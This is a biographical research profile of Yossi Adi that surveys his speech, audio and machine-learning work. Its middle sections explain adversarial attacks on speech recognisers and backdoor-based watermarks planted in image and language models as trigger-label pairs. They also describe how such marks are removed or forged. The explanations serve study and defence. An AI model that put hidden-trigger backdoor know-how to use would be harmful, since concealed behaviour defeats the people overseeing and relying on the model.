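# Yossi Adi: career and research in speech, audio and machine learning

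## Who is Yossi Adi, and what posts has he held?

Yossi Adi is an Israeli computer scientist who works on speech, audio and machine learning. He is an assistant professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where he heads the Spoken Language Processing Research Lab. In 2019 he joined FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research group, then called Facebook AI Research. His best-known work, almost all of it with large teams, includes a way to watermark neural networks, language models that learn from recorded speech, and the music generator MusicGen. He is also the drummer of the Tel Aviv band Lucille Crew.

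A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights. Training adjusts those weights, example by example, until the program's outputs are close to the desired ones. A language model is a neural network trained this way to predict the next item in a sequence, usually the next piece of text.

### Education and posts

The dates below come from Adi's *Curriculum Vitae* as it stood in April 2025.

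| Years | Degree or post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2013 | B.Sc. in computer science, summa cum laude | College of Management Academic Studies, Rishon LeZion |
| 2013–2014 | Software developer | MEDeduce |
| 2014–2015 | M.Sc. in computer science | Bar-Ilan University, Ramat Gan |
| 2015–2016 | Machine learning researcher | IBM Haifa Research Labs |
| 2016–2019 | Ph.D. in computer science | Bar-Ilan University |
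| 2017 | Research assistant | FAIR, New York |
| From 2019 | Research scientist | FAIR, Tel Aviv |
| From 2022 | Assistant professor (senior lecturer) | Hebrew University of Jerusalem |

At MEDeduce, Adi wrote algorithms that mined patients' medical records. He began working on speech during his master's degree under Joseph Keshet, who also supervised his doctorate. On his homepage, *Joseph Keshet*, Keshet gives his name as Joseph "Yossi" Keshet, so an interview with a "Yossi" from this circle may well be with Keshet rather than Adi. Keshet has since moved to the Technion, in Haifa.

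Adi's doctoral dissertation, *On the Robustness of Deep Neural Models and Their Applications to Speech Science*, covers two rather different bodies of work. The research on robustness concerns ways to fool neural networks and a watermark based on one of their weaknesses. For speech science, Adi built measuring tools for phoneticians. In the middle of this work, during his 2017 stay in New York, he worked on speech recognisers that output letters. The resulting paper came out in 2019 with Gabriel Synnaeve of FAIR as its last author, and Synnaeve has been one of Adi's most frequent co-authors since.

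### Measuring voice onset time

To pronounce "p", "t", "k", "b", "d" or "g", a speaker blocks the flow of air and then releases it in a short burst. Voice onset time is the gap between this burst and the start of voicing, the vibration of the vocal folds. It helps listeners tell "pin" from "bin". Clinicians use it to describe how disorders such as aphasia affect speech, and linguists use it to compare languages. When voicing starts before the burst, the value is negative and the consonant is called prevoiced. In English, "p", "t" and "k" always have positive values, while "b", "d" and "g" can have positive or negative ones. In Dutch, French and Spanish, "b", "d" and "g" are usually prevoiced.

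Researchers mostly measured all this by hand, marking on the waveform where the burst and the voicing began. Both events are so brief that a program could replace hand-marking only if it came within a few milliseconds of the human marks. Hand-marking took phonetics researchers hundreds of hours of skilled work a year. It was also subjective, and in *Automatic measurement of vowel duration via structured prediction*, Adi, Keshet and colleagues (2016) called subjective manual annotation a key barrier to phonetic studies that others can scale up and replicate.

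Nearly all earlier programs for measuring voice onset time assumed that voicing follows the burst, which rules out prevoiced consonants. The one exception that Adi's team knew of ran two classifiers side by side, each with its own custom features. *Automatic Measurement of Voice Onset Time and Prevoicing using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) replaced the two classifiers with a single recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of what it has already read. Adi and Keshet wrote the paper with two linguists, Olga Dmitrieva of Purdue University and Matt Goldrick of Northwestern University.

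The method has two stages. First, the program describes each millisecond of the recording with 63 numbers, such as the energy in different frequency bands and how often the wave crosses zero. From these the network computes four probabilities for that millisecond: that it belongs to silence, to prevoicing, to the burst or to the vowel. Such guesses are noisy, and real speech does not flicker between burst and silence. So the second stage looks for the best way to cut the recording into regions that follow each other in the proper order. Each possible cut has a score,

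$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat{P}(y_t \mid x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the description of millisecond $t$, $y_t$ is the region in which the cut places it, and $\hat{P}$ is the network's probability for that region. The program finds the best-scoring cut for the order silence, prevoicing, burst, vowel, then does the same with prevoicing left out, and keeps whichever total is higher. That choice settles whether the consonant is prevoiced. The boundaries give the voice onset time.

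For positive values, the team trained the network on four speakers reading tongue twisters ("pin bin bin pin") and tested it on five others. The network came within 2 milliseconds of the human measurement on 75.3% of the 8,628 test items, and within 5 milliseconds on 91.9%. AutoVOT, an earlier program by Morgan Sonderegger and Keshet, reached 50.5% and 79.1% after training on the same data. Both programs came within 50 milliseconds on about 99% of items, so AutoVOT already made few large errors, and the network's improvement was in precision.

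The network was clearly close to the human marks in most cases, but the reported figures are not enough to tell whether it was as close as a second human would have been. The measurements of the two trained coders had a correlation of 0.996 on a sample of 257 items. However, a correlation stays high even when one coder always places the mark a few milliseconds later than the other, and the team did not report how often the two coders fell within 2 milliseconds of each other.

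On 372 test items from English speakers and Portuguese-English bilinguals, the network detected prevoicing with 97.8% accuracy, and all its errors were false alarms. It did less well when the team tested the network trained at Northwestern on speakers recorded at Purdue. Measurements were accurate to within 5 milliseconds for 91.9% of "b", "d" and "g" sounds, but only 81.6% of "p", "t" and "k" sounds. Another 11% of the "p", "t" and "k" measurements were off by more than 50 milliseconds, which amounts to a complete miss. The paper calls performance on the new recordings "quite high", which seems a little generous for "p", "t" and "k".

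The team suggested training both stages together as an improvement, and Adi, Keshet, Goldrick and Emily Cibelli built a model of that kind the following year. *Dr.VOT* (Shrem, Goldrick and Keshet, 2019), which Adi did not co-write, reported a system that measures both positive and negative values and stays accurate on new collections of recordings without retraining.

### What a sentence vector contains

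At IBM, Adi worked on text. Many language programs turn each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a sentence embedding, for another program to use. In 2016, people compared embeddings mainly by how well they worked in a final task, such as judging whether a review is favourable. This ranked the embeddings but showed little about what they contained.

Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, tried a more direct test, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2017. Take the embedding alone, without the sentence, and train a small classifier to recover one simple property of the sentence from it. If no classifier can learn to do this, the property is not there in any usable form. The team chose three properties:

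- **Length.** The classifier picks one of eight length ranges. Always choosing the most common range would be right 20.1% of the time.
- **Word content.** Given the embedding and the vector for one word, the classifier decides whether the word occurs in the sentence. Guessing gives 50%.
- **Word order.** Given the embedding and the vectors for two words from the sentence, it decides which came first. Guessing again gives 50%.

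In the word-content test, when wrong answers were drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, classifiers tended to memorise which words were usually right without using the sentence. The team therefore took each wrong answer from words that were the right answer for some other sentence.

They ran the tests on two main kinds of embedding, each in sizes from 100 to 1,000 numbers. The simpler kind was an average of ready-made vectors for the words in a sentence. The other came from an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, trained to encode a sentence as one vector from which a second network, the decoder, could reproduce the sentence.

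The LSTM predictably did well on length (82% to 87%, given enough dimensions) and on order (up to 91%). More surprisingly, the averaged vectors scored 45% to 65% on length and 70% on order, even though averaging discards word order and doesn't explicitly record length. At the smaller sizes, they also beat the LSTM on word content by a wide margin.

The classifier can tell sentence length from the size of the averaged word vector. The values in word vectors scatter around zero, so they partly cancel when averaged, and they cancel more when there are more words. If the word vectors were independent and centred exactly on zero, the average of $n$ of them would have a typical magnitude proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and a twenty-word sentence would get a vector about half as long as a five-word one. To check that the classifier wasn't relying on particular words, the team replaced every word with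 a random one from the dictionary, and accuracy dropped only slightly. Word order seems to be predictable because some English words tend to come before others, so knowing which two words are present is already a decent clue to their order.

Such networks were usually judged by how faithfully the decoder reproduced the sentence. But when the LSTM's embeddings grew from 750 to 1,000 dimensions, its reproductions got better while the embeddings became worse at identifying words. The team guessed that the larger decoder had learned enough about English to fill in words that were no longer captured in the embedding. Anyone who used reproduction quality to choose an embedding for another purpose would therefore have picked the wrong one.

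As the team said, these tests cover surface features and leave out grammar and meaning. The test sentences also came from the encoders' training text, so the figures are roughly a best case. And a successful classifier shows that a vector contains information, but not that any later program uses it. The approach was easy to reuse, though. *Multi-task Learning for Universal Sentence Embeddings* (2018) used the length test alongside others, such as predicting parts of speech.

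### The laboratory in Jerusalem

Adi's dissertation won the Israeli Association for Artificial Intelligence's prize for best doctoral dissertation in 2020. By then he was at FAIR in Tel Aviv. The Hebrew University appointed him in 2022, and in 2023 he received an Alon Scholarship, an award for outstanding faculty members.

His laboratory works on speech recognition, cleaning up noisy recordings, generating speech and other audio, and language models for speech. According to Hebrew University's *Spoken Language Processing Research Lab* page, all the lab's code and trained models are public. Hebrew is a recurring interest, and the Israel Innovation Authority funded a dataset of modern spoken Hebrew from 2022 to 2024. In 2023 the lab helped organise iSpeech, the first Israeli seminar on processing speech and audio with neural networks, and it helped organise a second in 2025.

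The Hebrew University and Meta run a joint doctoral programme. Aschheim (2022) announced in October of that year, in *Hebrew University and Meta AI Launch Joint AI PhD Program*, that Meta would give the students mentors, scholarships and access to its computing facilities, and that the results would be open to the scientific community and to industry. Access to computing is important in this field because training a large model can cost more than a university group has to spend. The announcement does not mention Adi, but his lab wrote on its news page, "We started a New PhD program between HUJI and FAIR".

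### Collaborators

Adi's homepage lists 89 conference papers, 15 journal articles and 13 preprints, and his co-authors changed with his posts. In the early years he wrote mostly with Keshet and Goldrick, and was usually first author, the position that normally goes to whoever did most of the work. Felix Kreuk began publishing with Adi and Keshet in 2018 and kept writing with Adi throughout Adi's time at Meta. Adi's other regular co-authors from Meta were Synnaeve, Alexandre Défossez and Jade Copet, who worked with him on audio compression and music, and Emmanuel Dupoux and Wei-Ning Hsu, who worked with him mostly on speech.

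Since 2022 Adi has had more co-authors from Jerusalem. Roy Schwartz writes papers on language models with him, and the two jointly supervise doctoral work. Sagie Benaim is a co-author on the papers that combine images or video with sound or text. In April 2025 Adi's CV named five doctoral students: Gallil Maimon, Michael Hassid, Alon Ziv, Arnon Turetzky and Or Tal. Adi is listed last on many of his papers with them, the usual place for the senior researcher in machine learning. His groups of co-authors overlap. Maimon and Hassid worked with Copet, Kreuk and Synnaeve on CWM, a 2025 language model for computer code, and in 2024 Keshet was a co-author again, on a collection of Hebrew speech.

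### Present position

For some years Adi held his university and Meta posts at the same time. In an earlier version of his homepage, he described himself as a part-time research scientist at FAIR. His April 2025 CV still listed the FAIR post as current, and a biography for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning named both institutions.

By August 2026 Adi's homepage listed only his Hebrew University post and his leadership of the laboratory, and did not mention Meta. Adi had also added a line saying that he was starting "something new at the intersection of AI, scientific research, and compute" and inviting interested people to write to him. He does not say whether this is a company, who else is involved, or what it means for his other work, and no public announcement seems to have followed. He also does not say that he has left Meta, and he may have removed it from the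 page for another reason, so his status at FAIR since 2025 is best treated as unknown.

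## How do the attacks and the watermark from his doctoral years work?

An adversarial example is an ordinary input, such as a photograph or recording, changed so slightly that people rarely notice, yet enough to make a neural network give a wrong answer. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to increase the error. Both use the gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each weight or input value would affect the error.

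### Fooling a speech recogniser

By 2017 researchers had many ways to attack image classifiers, which give one label per picture. Speech recognisers were harder to attack. In *Houdini* (2017), Cisse, Adi, Neverova and Adi's adviser Keshet attacked them, along with programs that locate people's joints or label every part of a street scene.

The standard measure for a speech recogniser is its word error rate, which is the number of words it substitutes, drops or inserts, divided by the length of the correct transcript. An attacker would like to increase this rate directly, but it has no useful gradient. A very slight change to the recording usually leaves the transcript the same, while a slightly larger one changes a word and makes the rate jump. Developers therefore train recognisers on a smooth substitute, most often the CTC loss, which depends on how probable the network makes the correct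 transcript. This works well enough for training, but a worse CTC loss doesn't guarantee more wrong words. An attack on it can use up its small allowance of distortion lowering the probability of words that the network still gets right.

The Houdini loss keeps the word error rate and multiplies it by something smooth:

$$\bar{\ell}_H = P_{\gamma \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)}\left[\,g(x,y) - g(x,\hat{y}) < \gamma\,\right] \cdot \ell(\hat{y}, y)$$

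Here $x$ is the recording, $y$ the correct transcript, $\hat{y}$ a wrong one, and $g$ the network's score for a transcript. The last factor, $\ell(\hat{y}, y)$, is the word error rate of the wrong transcript. The first factor is the probability that a random number $\gamma$, drawn from a bell curve, exceeds the correct transcript's score minus the wrong one's. This probability rises smoothly towards 1 as the wrong transcript's score increases relative to the correct one's, so the product has a gradient that an attacker can follow. When $\hat{y}$ is the network's actual output, the product never exceeds the true error, and it approaches the true error as the wrong transcript's lead grows. In the speech tests that aimed only to raise the error rate, $\hat{y}$ was always "Forty Two", a reference to Douglas Adams.

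The team's recogniser had a word error rate of 12% on clean audiobook recordings. At the smallest distortion they tried, an attack through the CTC loss raised the rate to 20%, and the Houdini attack raised it to about 46%, 2.3 times as high. In a listening test with about 100 people, listeners could tell 53.73% of the altered clips from the originals, compared with 50% for guessing, though the paper does not give the distortion level of those clips. Making the recogniser output a particular sentence was much harder. It worked only roughly, and only when the sentence sounded like the real one.

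The team also played some clips to a phone running Google Voice, whose internals they could not see, and its transcripts were badly garbled. They showed only a few examples, but an adversarial example made on one network often fools another. This property, called transfer, later mattered for Adi's watermark.

### Proving that a copied model is yours

A company that sells a trained model hands over a file of numbers, which the buyer can copy and resell. In *The Ubiquity of Machine Learning and its Challenges to Intellectual Property*, written for lay readers, co-author Carsten Baum (2018) pointed out that a digital signature fails if even one bit of the file changes, and a thief can retrain a model slightly without making it less accurate. Keeping the model on the seller's own servers doesn't always work, because some customers have medical data they must keep private, and a car may have no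 internet connection. The proof of origin therefore has to lie in how the model behaves.

In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) put the watermark in the model's mistakes. Neural networks have far more weights than they need, so someone can train one to give chosen wrong answers on particular inputs while it behaves normally on everything else. This is called a backdoor. Security researchers had treated backdoors as a threat, but the team used one as a signature, in four steps.

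1. The owner picks a trigger set, a secret collection of inputs with wrong labels. The team took 100 abstract images unrelated to the model's task and gave each a random class. One of them became an "automobile".
2. The owner trains the model on the ordinary data and the trigger set together. The team added two trigger images to each batch of training photographs, which worked better than adding four or eight.
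3. The owner publishes a cryptographic commitment to every trigger image and label. A commitment is like a sealed envelope: nobody else can read what is inside, and the owner cannot change it later. A public time stamp shows that the owner did not make up the triggers after seeing someone else's model.
4. In a dispute, the owner opens the envelopes for a judge. The judge checks that the contents match the commitments, that the labels really are wrong, and that the suspect model gives those labels for nearly all the trigger images.

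The last step reveals the secret triggers, and anyone who has seen them can train the model to stop responding to them. The basic scheme therefore needs a judge who keeps them private. An owner could embed several trigger sets and reveal one per dispute, but each set uses some of the model's capacity, and too many would hurt its accuracy.

The paper also sketches a version that anyone could check any number of times, using a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Somebody has to look at an image to confirm that its label is wrong, so the owner commits to more triggers than necessary and opens about half of them at random. If the opened triggers have wrong labels, most of the unopened ones almost certainly do too. The team left an efficient version of this proof as an open problem.

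### What the watermark has to guarantee

The paper requires four properties, and defines three of them as games that an attacker should almost never win:

- Unchanged accuracy. The marked model does its job as well as an unmarked one.
- Unremovability. An attacker who has the model and the commitments, and knows how the method works, cannot produce an equally accurate model that fails the judge's test.
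- Unforgeability. Someone who has seen only the commitments cannot convince a judge that the triggers are theirs.
- No trivial ownership. Nobody can prepare a trigger set in advance and use it to claim models they have never seen.

A watermark can be unremovable only if the attacker's computing time is limited, because anyone with enough data and computing power can train a new model without it.

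The team proved that their scheme has all four properties if the commitments are secure and the backdoor is "strong", which among other things means hard to remove without knowing the triggers. Cryptographers have commitment schemes they trust, but the proof only assumes that backdoors in real networks are strong, so the case for unremovability rests on experiments.

The protection against false claims is easier to check by hand. Take a model with ten classes, trained by someone who has never seen the trigger set. Whatever label it gives to an abstract image, the owner's random label has a 1 in 10 chance of being the same. Over 100 images one expects about 10 matches, give or take 3. The chance of 100 matches is $10^{-100}$. Even a lenient judge who accepted 50 matches would condemn an innocent model with a probability of only

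$$\sum_{k=50}^{100} \binom{100}{k} (0.1)^k (0.9)^{100-k} \approx 6 \times 10^{-24}.$$

The team's own unmarked ten-class model matched 7 labels. This argument holds however the suspect model treats odd images, because all the randomness is in the labels, provided the owner really drew them at random.

### The 2018 experiments

The team tested the scheme on ResNet-18, a standard image network, with three collections of photographs: CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet (about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes).

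| Photographs | Model | Accuracy on test photographs | Triggers given the owner's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Unmarked | 93.42% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Marked from the start | 93.81% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Marked after training | 93.65% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | Unmarked | 74.01% | 1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Marked from the start | 73.67% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | Marked after training | 73.62% | 100% |
| ImageNet | Unmarked | 66.64% | 0% |
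| ImageNet | Marked from the start | 66.51% | 100% |

Marking cost at most 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 the marked models came out slightly ahead.

The team then tried to remove the mark by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further. They assumed the thief had as much data and training time as the owner had used. Marks present from the start of training survived all four kinds of fine-tuning on the CIFAR models with little change. On ImageNet, a fine-tuned model had 66.62% accuracy and still gave the owner's label for every trigger. Marks added after training were weaker, and the harshest fine-tuning removed much of them. This helps the owner because a thief can only add a second mark to a stolen model after it has been trained. Fine-tuning then weakens the thief's mark and leaves the original in place.

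Marked models kept fewer of their triggers when the team retrained them on a different set of photographs. A CIFAR-10 model kept 72 of its 100 triggers, a CIFAR-100 model 62, and an ImageNet model 24. Chance alone would produce about 10, 1 and 0.1 matches, so all three results are still overwhelming evidence of copying. However, all three models would fail the judge's test in the paper, which allows a miss rate only about as high as the model's normal error rate. The team also had to restore each model's original output layer before checking, which a judge cannot do just by sending images to a suspect's service.

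### How the watermark has fared

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* has 687 citations in Scopus, a citation database. IBM researchers published a related watermarking scheme in the same year as Adi's team. According to Dark Reading's *Companies Borrow Attack Technique to Watermark Machine Learning Models*, IBM built a framework on its scheme and explored offering watermarking as a service.

The claim that the mark is hard to remove has held up less well. Designers of watermarks had mostly tested their own schemes against a few attacks of their choosing. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, tested eleven schemes, including the 2018 one, against a much larger common set of attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Every scheme failed against at least one attack. Combining attacks removed every mark and left the models accurate, though no single attack from the earlier literature removed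 them all. This seems to settle that a capable thief can remove the mark from an image classifier.

In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed how a dishonest accuser can claim ownership of an independently trained model. Because adversarial examples transfer between models, the accuser can prepare images that many separately trained models will get wrong in the same way, and commit to them as a trigger set that innocent models will match. The time stamp doesn't prevent this, because the accuser can commit to the images before the victim's model exists. The attack succeeded against all five schemes that Liu and colleagues tested, including the 2018 one, and against Amazon's commercial image service, Rekognition.

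The calculation with 100 triggers is still correct, but it applies only if someone drew the labels honestly. The 2018 proof relied on the assumption that models give more or less random outputs on images outside their task, and transfer breaks that assumption. In principle, a neutral party could draw the labels, which would restore the chance argument, but the owner would have to involve that party before training the model.

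### Fingerprints for language models

Much of this research now concerns language models, where people usually call the mark a fingerprint. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) defines a fingerprint as a trigger prompt paired with a target completion. The owner sends the prompt to a suspect model and checks whether the output begins with the completion. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) dates several designs to 2024, including Instructional Fingerprinting, by Xu and colleagues, and Chain&Hash, by Russinovich and Salem. Chain&Hash uses cryptography to choose the fingerprints.

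The requirement of unchanged accuracy has become "harmlessness", which the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) defines as keeping text quality and scores on a broad range of tasks essentially the same. Language models also bring a new requirement, that the trigger be text nobody types by chance but still natural enough to get past a filter for strange prompts. Accidental triggers were less of a concern with image classifiers, because users would rarely submit an abstract picture by mistake.

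Thieves can fine-tune a language model, or merge it with another by combining the weights of the two. Reports on whether the older fingerprints survive this conflict:

- In *KinGuard* (2026), merging quickly erased both Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain&Hash.
- In *ForgetMark* (2026), Chain&Hash faded quickly but Instructional Fingerprinting partly survived.
- In *DNF* (2026), Instructional Fingerprinting held up well under merging and kept a 100% success rate after fine-tuning, which reduced a hash-based fingerprint to 0%.

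The choice of model may explain some of this, since the *KinGuard* experiment merged a Llama 2 model and the other two comparisons used Mistral models. The results also call for some caution because each of the three papers compares the older fingerprints with a new one that it introduces.

The new designs do better in their designers' tests. KinGuard's success rate stayed near 100% in every merge. ForgetMark trains the model to forget certain facts and uses the gap as the mark. It survived merging well, but the facts gradually came back with further training. The fingerprint in *From Bits to Beliefs* (September 2026) carries a message with an error-correcting code, so the owner can still read it if some bits are lost. It survived all four merging methods in three model families when the marked model made up 40% of the mix. At much smaller shares, some bits were lost, but the code could still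 repair the message.

The older image watermarks also passed their designers' tests, but outsiders broke them with a wider range of attacks. Until somebody does the same to these fingerprints, finding one in a suspect model is good evidence of copying, provided the owner chose the triggers honestly, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the model wasn't copied.

### Marking the output instead

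The 2018 watermark helps to decide whether a particular model is a copy. It can't help someone who has only a song and wants to know whether a model made it, because that requires a mark in the song itself.

Companies usually add an inaudible signal after the model has generated the audio. This works while they run the model themselves, but once the code is public, a user can delete the line that adds the signal. In *Latent Watermarking of Audio Generative Models* (2024), San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, including Adi, tried marking the training data instead, so that the model would learn to produce marked audio.

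They used MusicGen, in which a language model predicts a sequence of codes and a decoder turns them into sound. The codes come from a neural audio codec, a network that compresses sound into a short stream of codes and rebuilds the sound from them. The team designed a watermark that survives the codec's compression, added it to 20,000 hours of licensed music, and trained two MusicGen models from scratch on the marked music. They marked the training data rather than the decoder because anyone can replace the decoder fairly easily.

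The detector caught 98.6% of clips from the smaller model and wrongly flagged about 2 in 10,000 unmarked clips. Listeners rated the marked and unmarked models about equally. With one replacement decoder, the detector still caught 98.0% of clips. With another, it caught 95.1%, but false alarms rose to 4.3%. The mark was generally weaker than one added afterwards. When clips were compressed to AAC, a common audio format, the detector caught 81% of them, compared with 97% for the ordinary method. The team recommended adding the mark afterwards wherever possible.

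Fine-tuning on unmarked music was a bigger problem. At a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, detection fell from 98.3% to 76.5% after the mildest fine-tuning, which is the source of the abstract's "more than 75%". Detection fell to 45.6% at the next setting and to less than 2% at the strongest ones.

San Roman and colleagues replied that a thief who goes that far has little reason to steal the model. They measured the distance between the model's music and reference music, where a lower score is better. The strongest fine-tuning raised the score from 2.07 to about 3.7, compared with 3.84 for a new model trained only on the thief's data. This is a fair point about a thief who wants the original model's sound. But the score can also rise because the music has moved towards the style of the new training data, so the increase doesn't show that the music got worse.

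As the team acknowledged, the method's main drawback is that the owner has to train the model from scratch. *MusicMark* (2026) makes the same objection to methods that modify the generator, and adds that they may reduce quality. *LambdaMark* (2026) aims to protect people's recordings from voice cloning with a mark that a cloning model would learn and reproduce. It places the mark in features related to the audio's content, because existing watermarks seem to share low-level acoustic patterns that an attacker can exploit. The researchers who ran the MusicGen experiment concluded that watermarking is not enough without support from policies, education or monitoring.

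### Public statements on AI risk

Adi seems to have published no interview, essay or open letter on AI risk or governance, and his homepage contains no statement on either.

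## How can a model learn to speak from recordings, with little or no text?

Children learn to speak several years before they can read, but most language technology starts from written text. This leaves out many languages. Swiss German, dialectal Arabic and Igbo have millions of speakers between them, but little text or no widely used standard spelling. Even where text is plentiful, a transcript gives the words of a conversation without the tone of voice, the emotion or the stress on a particular word.

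In 2021 a team at FAIR that included Adi built a speech language model, which predicts sound the way an ordinary language model predicts text.

### From sound to units and back

*On Generative Spoken Language Modeling from Raw Audio* (Lakhotia, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021) combined three stages, each trained without transcripts.

1. **Sound to units.** An encoder describes every 20 milliseconds of sound with a list of 768 numbers, so the fragment becomes nine lists. The best encoder, HuBERT, had learned to do this from 960 hours of audiobooks by filling in stretches that its designers had hidden. A clustering program has already sorted many such lists into 50, 100 or 200 groups, and it replaces each new list with the number of the nearest group. In the paper's own illustration the result is 10 11 11 11 21 32 32 32 21. These numbers are discrete speech units. The system then drops immediate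 repeats, which leaves 10 11 21 32 21.
2. **Units to more units.** A language model reads 10 11 21 32 21 and gives a probability to every unit that could come next. The system picks one at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step. The model learned the probabilities from 6,000 hours of recordings.
3. **Units to sound.** A synthesiser turns the new sequence into audio. Because the repeats are gone, it has to work out how long each sound should last. It learned from recordings of a single reader, so the system answers in her voice whoever spoke the prompt.

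### What the first system could say

Researchers usually score text models on how well they predict the next item, but these scores aren't comparable between systems that use different sets of units. The team instead ran the generated speech through a speech recogniser and applied ordinary text measures to the transcript, with human listeners as a check.

The first and third stages worked well. When the system repeated audiobook recordings using 200 HuBERT units, listeners who transcribed the speech got 10.8% of the characters wrong, compared with 10.7% when a conventional text-to-speech program read the true text.

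The language model was weaker, although the listeners' ratings hardly show it. They rated its continuations of a three-second prompt 4.32 out of 5 for grammar and meaning, compared with 4.38 for a system that worked from automatic transcripts. Stricter tests showed a clear difference. One test checked whether a model gave a real word such as "brick" a higher probability than a made-up one such as "blick". The best speech version failed 31% of the time and the transcript-based system 3%. On pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, where guessing fails half the time, the failure rates were 43% and 29%. The team suspected, probably correctly, that listeners gave some credit for clear, English-sounding speech.

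The samples support this. One version produced "but it is attendant from the people to defend himself from this information". At settings that made its output less random, it repeated "the property the property" or generated a garbled form of the announcement that opens LibriVox audiobooks.

The approach did capture things that a transcript leaves out. Nguyen, Kharitonov and colleagues, including Adi, trained a model on 2,000 hours of two-person conversations (*Generative Spoken Dialogue Language Modeling*, 2022). It generated both sides at once, with laughter, and its turn-taking was more natural than that of a system that used text as an intermediate step.

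### Starting from a text model

In *Textually Pretrained Speech Language Models*, Hassid, Remez and colleagues (2023) tried to get the missing grammar and meaning from text. Their method, TWIST, takes a trained text model, replaces its vocabulary of word pieces with speech units, and trains the whole network further on recordings. It wasn't obvious that this would work, because a spoken word takes 12 to 25 units, while a text model usually needs only one or two pieces per word.

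Models that started from a text model and trained on a tenth of the recordings did at least as well as models that started from random weights and trained on all of them. Starting from an image model gave worse results than starting from random weights, so the benefit seems to come from language in particular.

The team's largest model had 13 billion weights and learned from about 150,000 hours of English speech. To test it, they turned a set of written stories into audio. The model gets the first four sentences of a story and two possible endings, and passes if it gives the right ending a higher probability. In the easier version, the wrong ending comes from an unrelated story, so the model can pass by staying on topic. In the harder version, the wrong ending was written for that story, and choosing the right one takes common sense.

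The 13-billion-parameter model scored 76.4% on the easier version and 55.4% on the harder one, where guessing gives 50%. People scored 90.2% and 79.9%. A model a tenth of the size scored 52.4% on the harder version. Hassid and colleagues wrote that they saw no major transfer of knowledge about meaning from the text model.

The advantage of starting from a text model also depends on the task. *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (2026) compares the two starting points on a much larger mixture of audio and text. The model that started from random weights ended with a 7.0% word error rate in speech recognition, against 17.3% for the one that started from a text model. The model that started from a text model did better on knowledge tests early in training.

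### Do speech models need far more computing?

Cuervo and Marxer (2024), in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, trained more than 50 speech models from random weights to find out how quickly they improve. Until scores level off, a model's score $Q$ on a language test grows with the computation $C$ spent on training as

$$Q \propto C^{\gamma}.$$

For grammar, $\gamma$ was 0.066 for text models and 0.021 for speech models. Giving a text model $k$ times as much computation multiplies its score by $k^{0.066}$. For the same gain, a speech model needs $k^{0.066/0.021} = k^{3.14}$ times as much computation, so if the text model needs ten times as much, the speech model needs about 1,400 times as much. The same calculation gives about 500 times for the harder story test and 36 times for the easier one.

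Two studies from Adi's laboratory had more hopeful results. In *Slamming*, Maimon, Elmakies and Adi (2025) limited themselves to 24 hours, excluding data preparation, on one A5000, a graphics processor of the kind most academic labs can get. They started from a small text model, Qwen2.5, and added short stories read by a speech synthesiser to the real recordings. For the last half hour they trained the model to prefer sensible continuations over silly ones. It scored 82.0% on the easier story test, compared with the 70.5% that Cuervo and Marxer's formula predicted for that amount of computation.

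In *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models*, Maimon, Hassid and colleagues (2025) trained several dozen models on sequences that switch between text and speech mid-sentence. "The cat" might appear as text, the next few words as speech units, and "the mat" as text again. To predict what follows a switch, the model has to connect the two forms. Mixing text and speech had made results worse in the one-day experiment, perhaps because it used too little compute, but it improved results with more training.

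It also changed the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training data. At one level of computation, the best model had 7 billion weights and was trained on 4.2 billion units and word pieces, whereas the earlier formula gave 463 million weights and 72 billion units.

| Model | Text used in training | Easier story test | Harder story test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three-stage system (2021) | None | 66.6% | 53.3% |
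| TWIST, 13 billion weights (2023) | Text model as starting point | 76.4% | 55.4% |
| Best model in the 2024 forecast study | Written stories turned into speech | 78.0% | 56.7% |
| *Slamming*, one processor for a day (2025) | Text model, written stories turned into speech | 82.0% | 58.0% |
| Interleaved model, 7 billion weights (2025) | All of these, plus text mixed with speech | 88.3% | 66.7% |
| People | | 90.2% | 79.9% |

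The last two models' scores in the table are somewhat inflated because the synthetic training stories and the test stories share one artificial voice. Maimon and colleagues found that training on that voice alone gave much better scores on stories in that voice than in others. When they tested the interleaved model with four different voices, its score stayed at 88.3% on the easier test but fell to 60.3% on the harder one. SpiritLM, an earlier interleaved model from Meta, scored 90.0% and 62.8% with those voices after about eleven times as much computation. Nearly matching it with so much less computation is still a considerable achievement.

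The forecast was about models that learn from speech alone, so none of this refutes it. The newer models start with knowledge that others had already extracted from text, and the comparisons don't count that earlier training. Maimon and colleagues reply that text models are freely available, so nobody needs to train one again, which is a good practical argument for English.

### Text in the middle layers

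*Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) examines what happens inside such models. A network processes its input in layers, and normally only the last layer produces a prediction. The team also applied that final prediction step to every earlier layer, to see which unit or word piece each would predict.

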